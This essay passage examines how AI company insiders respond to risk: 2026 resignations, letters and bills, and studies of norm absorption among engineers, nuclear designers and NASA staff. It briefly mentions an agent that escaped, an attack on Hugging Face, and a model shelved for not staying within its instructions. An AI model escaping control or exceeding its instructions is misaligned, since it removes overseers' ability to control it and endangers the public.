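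Warnings may still have affected how strongly companies reacted. It is harder for a company to treat an escaped agent as merely a technical fault to fix quickly when over a thousand people in the industry have just asked for a slower pace. Nolan writes that the summer's pauses were partly a response to the growing concern. Coxon wrote in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had also made agreements on pace between American companies more feasible.

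The incidents probably led to the letter, the pauses, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. If so, these events would have come close together even if none had caused another. Isolating the effect of Coxon's resignation would require knowing what would have happened in September after the same incidents without it. The dates also don't show how long a change will last. Nolan reports that on 28 August, soon after its first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time.

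### Congress since October

A week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. The agreement ended without producing a law. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

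In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their electricity and water use, so the result can't show how many voters had heard a researcher's warning, let alone acted on it.

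Several proposals now resemble what insiders have asked for. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and he has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

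### Leaving or staying to object

Departures attract attention because they require sacrifice. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos under an order not to discuss his reasons, whereas Coxon could explain his to 100 million people by the next morning. Coxon also stopped contributing to models he considered dangerous, although Anthropic can probably replace him. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race and saw himself as one more insider's voice.

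Departures also leave a company without its most worried critics, as Hirschman warned. After several waves of resignations and a failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman, leaders may start to see safety researchers as troublemakers.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued for quiet objection in an online debate. He expected a memo or a blunt message in a widely read staff channel to influence colleagues more than a public statement would, and with less risk. Companies usually decide who may speak to journalists, and someone who embarrasses them may not get permission again. He also thought a large company is too disorganised for its press policy to reveal much about the rest of the company. An insider can learn which teams will listen and work with them.

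His opponent in the debate, who wants a worldwide halt, replied that silence misleads people. When safety researchers discuss their methods cheerfully in public and keep their fear private, listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control. He thought researchers should stay only if they can say openly that the race is reckless, and should otherwise resign and explain why. A former OpenAI researcher agreed, based on his own experience. At one point he hardly cared whether he stayed, yet he was still afraid to say things that might get him fired, and he could rarely name a specific threat that justified the fear. He came to believe that working quietly on the inside tends to strengthen the taboo against honesty.

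The DeepMind researcher had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. The July letter got over 1,300 signatures, but for a milder request, so it doesn't prove him wrong. It does show that a large group can object in public and keep their jobs, and signing together spreads the risk that a lone critic bears. Hubinger and Marks went further under their own names. But Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so it might tolerate such remarks more readily than its competitors would. Anthropic also benefits from this tolerance, because an employer that lets people say frightening things looks honest to recruits and regulators while it continues to build AI.

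Objecting inside a company can also end badly. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to the objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her colleagues will decide for themselves why she was dismissed. Alex Turner tried to stop the Pentagon deal through persuasion while he was at Google DeepMind, but failed. In September 2026, after leaving, he called in the Guardian for stronger government controls. The public knows about his attempt inside the company only because he resigned and described it.

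Successful objections are even harder to see. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The people who designed those tests, and anyone who argued that a bad result should stop a valuable product, may have done more to slow that model than any resignation, but outsiders don't know their names or whether anyone objected.

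The record of departures is also incomplete. Buck Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading companies because they thought them too careless, and most had not directly criticised their employers afterwards. One observer counted roughly six people who left OpenAI with a clear public rebuke. Judging departures by Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon therefore means looking only at the few most outspoken people. Among those who stayed, it is hard to count either the people who stopped something or the people who achieved nothing.

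## Surveys and fieldwork on how newcomers take on a field's norms

Some insiders who never object have given up, and others have come to agree with their colleagues. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to join. In the earlier invented example, an entrant who lost about 45% of her safety benefit would have done no good overall by joining.

### Absorption, persuasion and silence

Suppose the graduate joins a frontier AI company thinking that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three years later she puts the chance at 8%. She may have learned something, for example by watching dozens of safety tests in which the models behaved better than she expected. Or her salary, her friends and her manager's approval may have made the lower figure more comfortable to believe. The term "absorption" covers only the second kind of change, which comes from social or financial pressure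 and not from argument.

A newcomer was persuaded by the evidence if she would have reached the same view from it without the pay, the friendships and the job. Nobody can run this exact test on a real person. She can't reliably judge the answer herself either, because people who absorb a belief usually pick up the arguments for it too. Many changes of view will come from both the evidence and these circumstances, since a company also affects which evidence its staff see and which arguments they hear most often.

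If outsiders who see the same test results change their minds as much as she did, the evidence probably changed hers. If her views have moved only on questions where the company has money at stake, pressure is a more likely cause. Going back to her old view soon after leaving also suggests pressure, though by then she may be under pressure from new friends.

An employee who still believes in the 20% but no longer mentions it has gone quiet without absorbing the company's view. The former OpenAI researcher who was afraid to say things that might get him fired had kept his beliefs. Unlike people who have absorbed the company's view, silent employees still have disagreements to voice, and they can do so quickly when speaking becomes safer, as some of the 1,300 people who signed the employees' letter in July 2026 may have done.

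### Why researchers have to follow the same people

A survey that questions people only once cannot separate selection from treatment. Imagine that company researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 9% on average, and similar researchers elsewhere put it at 19%. To find out where the gap came from, someone would have had to question both groups before any of them joined. The answers might look like this:

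| Group | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
| Did not join | 20% | 19% | −1 point |

In this invented case, eight of the ten points existed before anyone started work, so they are a selection effect. The estimate of the treatment effect is

Treatment effect = change among those who joined − change among those who did not = −3 − (−1) = −2 points

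Subtracting one group's change in views from the other's removes the effect of anything that changed everybody's mind, such as a year of reassuring news about AI. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed equally had nobody joined. That is doubtful if people tend to take these jobs when they are already becoming less worried.

Resignations can also create a false impression of change. If five researchers put the risk at 20% and five put it at 5%, the average is 12.5%. If three of the worried ones leave, the average drops to about 9%, although nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this mistake, a study has to question the same people repeatedly, including those who leave, which social scientists call a panel.

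There seems to be no published survey that tracks AI company staff from before they joined. The closest evidence comes from engineering students, most of whom presumably chose the subject for its own sake rather than to reduce its dangers.

### Erin Cech's engineering students

Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, followed students who started engineering in 2003 at four colleges in Massachusetts: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, the Olin College of Engineering and Smith College, which admits only women as undergraduates.

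She used four measures of concern for public welfare. For the first three, students rated how important each of these was to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, social consciousness, averaged their answers about how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding, and help people in need.

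An early analysis by Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, covered 245 students who had stayed in engineering. All four averages fell:

| Measure | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| How people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

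The main article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed in 2014. It covered 326 students, 55% of them at MIT, according to slides by Cech. In NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview with an engineers' magazine, she explained that students answered in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Those who went into engineering jobs answered a third time, 18 months after graduation. Concern for public welfare fell on all four measures between the first survey and the later ones. It did not return among those who took engineering jobs, according to notes on the article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*.

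In the larger sample, average social consciousness fell from 2.94 to 2.74. If both averages cover all 326 students, the published margins of error imply that individual answers typically differed from the average by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The fall was about a quarter of that, and many students probably changed very little.

The two largest falls in the early analysis are also hard to interpret. A student might have thought at 18 that successful engineers must understand how people use machines, then learned by 21 that many successful engineers design parts no customer ever sees. Her answer could therefore have changed even if she cared just as much about the public. The social consciousness questions are better evidence of a change in values because they were about what mattered to the students personally.

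### What caused the decline

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" that students learn from their programmes. It consists of three beliefs: that engineers should keep social and political questions out of technical work, that technical skills are separate from social skills and worth more, and that success reflects talent and effort. Students who hold the third belief may blame poor people for their own poverty and find it odd to raise the subject in an engineering class. She stresses in the interview that she does not think engineers are cold-hearted.

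Cech's evidence is that students who thought in their first year that their programme valued ethics, policy and a broad education showed more social consciousness later, and lost less of it. She describes this relationship as causal, but the data cannot establish that, because a student who already cares about ethics may notice it more often in lectures. These first impressions, together with the student's gender and college, accounted for less than 6% of the variation in how much social consciousness changed.

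IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues* reports that students' concern also declined at Smith College, which put the most emphasis on ethics and related subjects. This suggests that a college needs to do more than include such subjects, or that much of the decline had causes outside the curriculum.

The study's largest weakness is that it has no comparison group. Young adults in every subject may become less idealistic between 18 and 22. Cech told IEEE Spectrum that this was possible, but that engineering programmes would still be failing to counteract it. That is a fair criticism of the colleges, but if history students had changed just as much, studying engineering would have had no effect of its own.

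The early analysis also left out everyone who gave up engineering. Departures therefore can't have caused the decline, because the same people answered both times. But students who resisted the culture may have been more likely to leave, so those who remained would have been the most open to it.

### A later panel that found no decline

Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, tried to repeat part of this work. They surveyed 757 first-year students in 2015 at Arizona State University, Brigham Young University, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue University. They contacted the same students again in 2017 and 2019, and 226 answered all three times. For the comparison with Cech, they used the 278 who answered the first and last surveys, and four questions very similar to those in her social consciousness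 scale. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in who took part:

| Study | First year | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Cech (326 students) | 2.94 (2.87–3.01) | 2.74 (2.64–2.83) |
| Howland and colleagues (278 students) | 2.97 (2.90–3.04) | 2.95 (2.88–3.02) |

The two groups of students started out almost equally concerned, but only those in Cech's study became less so. The difference between the two groups' changes is more than twice the typical size of a chance error, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

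The timing of the studies may explain part of the difference. Of Cech's four social consciousness items, promoting racial understanding fell the most, from 2.59 to 2.20 in the early analysis, whereas the later students came to consider it more important. Howland and colleagues note that their study spanned the 2016 presidential election and intense national debates about race. If that is the reason, events outside the classroom can influence students' views more than what engineering programmes teach.

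The colleges differed too. More than half of Cech's students were at MIT, while the later study included a religious university and three large or specialised public ones. The two sets of averages also may not be strictly comparable. Cech says in one place that the social consciousness questions had four possible answers and in another that they had five, and the comparison is a problem if she used five.

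The later study could also have missed a decline. Its participants had volunteered for a survey about ethics, and nearly two thirds of them did not complete the final survey. Those who dropped out had given similar first-year answers to those who stayed, but the two groups may have diverged later, because students who had lost interest in social questions might well have ignored another long survey about them.

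The later study closely repeated only one of Cech's four measures. On related questions, its students generally shifted in the opposite direction from Cech's. Over time, more of them rejected the ideas that an engineer's first duty is to the employer and that users are completely responsible for risky uses of new technology. But in all three surveys, they ranked social considerations last of seven factors in engineering work, behind safety, cost, ease of manufacture and others.

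A general measure of willingness to excuse bad behaviour stayed level, but its "displacement of responsibility" component rose. This component includes the view that nobody should blame people for what they did under pressure. This change is more worrying for entrants, because people who think this way may do what a manager wants even though their values haven't changed.

Values and conduct can also diverge in other ways. Howland and colleagues describe an earlier study that surveyed 3,914 engineering students and resurveyed 450 of them two years later. The students volunteered more and reasoned better about ethical problems than before, but they were also more likely to cheat. A survey of AI researchers' beliefs might therefore be a poor predictor of what they would do just before a product launch.

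Together, the panel studies don't show that technical training reliably makes people care less. They provide even less evidence about a 30-year-old who joins a company because she fears its products, since she has thought about the danger for longer and will face much stronger financial incentives. Howland and colleagues are now following their students into work. Another planned project, *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, would survey students repeatedly at several California State University campuses and examine how the presence of military contractors affects their goals.

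### How many committed people drop out

Many people who enter AI to make it safer come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who helps start charities, reported on the movement's forum how many of 38 people he had known in it about five years earlier had stayed as committed. By his estimate, 16 of them had devoted around half of their resources to doing good, and the other 22 around a tenth. Somewhat under half of the first group and more than half of the second had since drifted away from that level of commitment.

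With only 16 people in the committed group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Savoie was also judging his own acquaintances, and he may have lost touch with people for reasons unrelated to their values.

The count also measures a different kind of change. Someone who stops donating after having children has not absorbed the norms of a dangerous field, while an entrant who comes to believe that her company's products are safe may still go to the movement's meetings and give away a tenth of her income. A useful count for entrants would record what they feared and what they planned to do about it when they joined, and again several years later.

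### Learning to work on nuclear weapons

In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved to Livermore, California, to study the people who designed them. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes life around the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Security rules kept him out of most of the site, so he interviewed staff elsewhere and took part in town life, including its churches.

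The scientists did not fit the activists' picture of them. Their political and religious views varied, and quite a few were liberals. Many had come for interesting physics, excellent equipment and more freedom than they expected to have at a university or an arms manufacturer. They all believed that nuclear weapons exist to prevent war by deterring attacks. If the weapons were never going to be used, designing better ones could seem compatible with wanting peace.

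Gusterson described how ordinary working life supported this belief. New staff waited while investigators examined their private lives for a security clearance. Once cleared, they could not discuss much of their work with their families, so they depended on colleagues for conversation about it. Young designers gained standing by working on nuclear tests, which Gusterson compared to rituals. A successful test also gave them experience of predicting and controlling an explosion, and made it easier to trust that people could control the weapons in general.

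He argued that activists had learned from one another to find the weapons terrifying, much as the scientists had learned to feel safe around them. He did not conclude that the scientists were hiding their guilt from themselves. His argument corrects the usual idea of absorption, because an entrant who leaves a circle of worried friends for a company moves from one set of social pressures to another, and her original fear may not have been a purely independent judgement either.

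Gusterson's fieldwork is good evidence about how a laboratory maintains a belief, but it can't show how many people the laboratory converted. He met most of the scientists long after they had joined and had to rely on their memories of what they used to think. Also, people who found the weapons unbearable would rarely have applied.

Many of the scientists also left decisions about using the weapons to politicians, as Joseph Rotblat recalled his colleagues doing at Los Alamos. This division of labour is reasonable in a democracy, but it also lets someone work on a weapon for decades without having to decide whether using it would be right.

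### How NASA came to accept damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation changed its idea of acceptable risk. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on official records and interviews, Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. The trouble had begun years earlier, when an early flight came back with hot-gas damage to the O-rings that engineers had not expected. They investigated, calculated that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights returned with similar or worse damage,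 the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If each exception raises the limit on allowed damage by 10%, eight exceptions more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). An engineer who would have refused to double the limit in one step might approve all eight.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. After so many successful flights with damaged seals, the engineers were expected to prove that this launch would be unsafe, and their data were too patchy to do so.

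This case is hard to classify as either absorption or persuasion. The engineers had tests and calculations at every step, so each decision looked like a response to evidence. The pressure came from the schedule and from the habit of comparing each flight with the last one instead of with the original design. Someone who joined NASA in 1985 would have learned from official documents that a certain amount of damage was normal, and could have believed it without anyone pressing her to.

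Vaughan chose the case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often small exceptions are dangerous. Engineers accept unexpected results all the time, usually without harm. Small changes to AI companies' safety policies raise similar doubts. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened a security requirement so that it no longer covered staff with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith wrote that he had not looked into such changes in detail and thought they might well have been reasonable. An employee who judges each revision separately could find every one reasonable and still end up with a much weaker policy.

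### People who keep their concerns but cannot act on them

Interviews in technology companies suggest that many insiders hold on to their concerns but lack the power to act on them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people whose work included bringing ethics into technology products. They described three main obstacles: product launches took priority over ethics, companies rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised a problem often took considerable personal risk.

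David Widder and colleagues studied a broader group in *It's about Power* (2023), using 115 survey responses from software engineers and 21 interviews. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses and surveillance. Even those with fairly strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their own security or because the organisation's incentives discouraged it.

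Both studies mainly describe constraint, partly because an engineer who has stopped seeing anything wrong has little reason to volunteer for an interview about ethical concerns. The studies help explain why insiders fall silent, but they would miss most people who have absorbed the field's norms.

Some future AI developers care about the ethics of AI before they start work. The page for the California project also summarises interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university. Most were deeply concerned about AI ethics and felt unprepared to deal with ethical issues at work, though some had come to share the apathy they saw in their programme. These students would be a good group to follow into their first jobs.

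### The pressures on someone inside an AI company

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee listed personal biases, including a social environment, a stable job with high status, fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure of being among those in the know. The employee felt sure that shares in the company mattered very little by comparison, having never noticed them affecting a decision. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the employee ranked the pressures wrongly.

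High pay influences people partly by making it expensive to leave. A commenter put Anthropic's current offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year. Someone who buys a house on that income may find it hard to conclude that the company should stop its main work. Refusing shares would reduce this pressure but not remove it because, as Carlsmith points out, a person may also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

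Friendship may influence judgement more than money does because people can't keep it separate as they can their finances. An employee who decides that a project is reckless also decides that the people she has lunch with are behaving recklessly. One commenter thought there might be truth in an argument from an earlier discussion that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does.

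A job can also narrow what someone thinks about. Suppose a newcomer joins a company wondering whether it should build a more powerful model, and her manager asks her to make the current one give dangerous advice less often. She can make progress on that task every week. After two years, she may know a great deal about it and rarely think about her original question. Nobody has argued her out of her views, and she may sincerely say that they haven't changed.

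Deference to colleagues is harder to judge, because they often know more. If ten experienced researchers think a model is safe, a newcomer should usually take that seriously. But if nine of them are relying on the tenth, she has heard only one independent opinion. If Samuel Marks is right that senior employees at Anthropic tend to be the most worried, a newcomer who deferred to them might become more worried. His remark counts against the idea that time inside a company always makes people less worried, though less worried people may be less likely to stay or be promoted there.

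### Precautions and Joe Carlsmith's terms

People who think absorption is a serious risk recommend that newcomers keep friends outside the company, live on much less than their salary, write down in advance what would make them leave, and get agreement on their freedom to publish. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours poll supported junior capabilities jobs only for people who stay in touch with others who worry about the risks.

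Carlsmith described his own precautions before he started at Anthropic:

| Risk | What he agreed or intended | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls what he says | Anthropic approves writing about his work there, and he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself | Whether he keeps publishing, and on what |
| Colleagues change his views | He will make a conscious effort to stay in contact with people who hold various views on AI | Whether his later writing differs from his earlier work |
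| Money makes it hard to leave | He will try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value | Very little |
| The job turns out to be a mistake | He hopes to admit it and leave | Whether he leaves, but not whether he should have |

The publishing terms are the firmest of these because he settled them with Anthropic in advance, but they still leave room for pressure. He planned to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI, and he acknowledged that social pressure, confidential information and a lack of time could all reduce what he says. He would treat a serious loss of his ability to write as a strong reason to leave.

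His long public record may be more useful than any promise about his state of mind. He published detailed views on AI risk before joining, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he wrote that he considered himself substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. If he later becomes much less worried, readers can compare his new arguments with the old ones and judge whether evidence explains the change. Most entrants lack such a record, but they could write down their estimates and reasons and give them to a friend.

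Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. He was right, since such a promise would also prevent him from learning. But if his views do shift, he will have to decide whether he has learned something or just absorbed his colleagues' views, and his judgement may already have changed by then. Conditions for leaving that other people can check would help. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" depends on what the employee considers reckless by then. "I will leave if the company releases a model that failed its own safety test" is much clearer, though the company could avoid meeting that condition by gradually relaxing the test.

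Carlsmith set no condition of this kind. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked what circumstances would justify it. Holden Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board, had said in answer to a similar question that he couldn't draw a line at any particular level of ability, and that much would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. This is a sensible view of a complicated decision, but it also shows why people find exact conditions hard to write.

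Giving money away is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity. According to a colleague, the company gives relatively early employees three dollars for every dollar they donate, on up to half of their shares. Suppose someone with shares worth $1 million pledges half. If the company's contribution rises and falls with the share price, charities stand to receive $2 million, and will lose $1 million of it if the price halves. Someone who cares about those charities as much as about her own bank balance has more reason to protect the share price after pledging than before. Her reasons are less selfish, but they could affect her judgement in the same way.

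Refusing the shares would avoid that problem. Carlsmith accepted his partly for their value to charity and for his own security and freedom, and he said he might change his mind as he learned more about the role. A commenter suggested that holding shares may make an employee more convincing when she asks colleagues to put safety first, because she also stands to lose money. This might work inside the company, but outsiders would probably trust someone without shares more.

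Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these precautions prevents absorption. People who take them are probably more alert to the danger, so they might keep their views longer even if the precautions did nothing. To test this fairly, researchers could recruit people who have just received job offers and record their beliefs before they decide. They could then randomly assign half of those who accept to write down checkable conditions for leaving and discuss them every six months with someone outside the company. The researchers would have to follow everyone for several years, including those who declined the offer or resigned.
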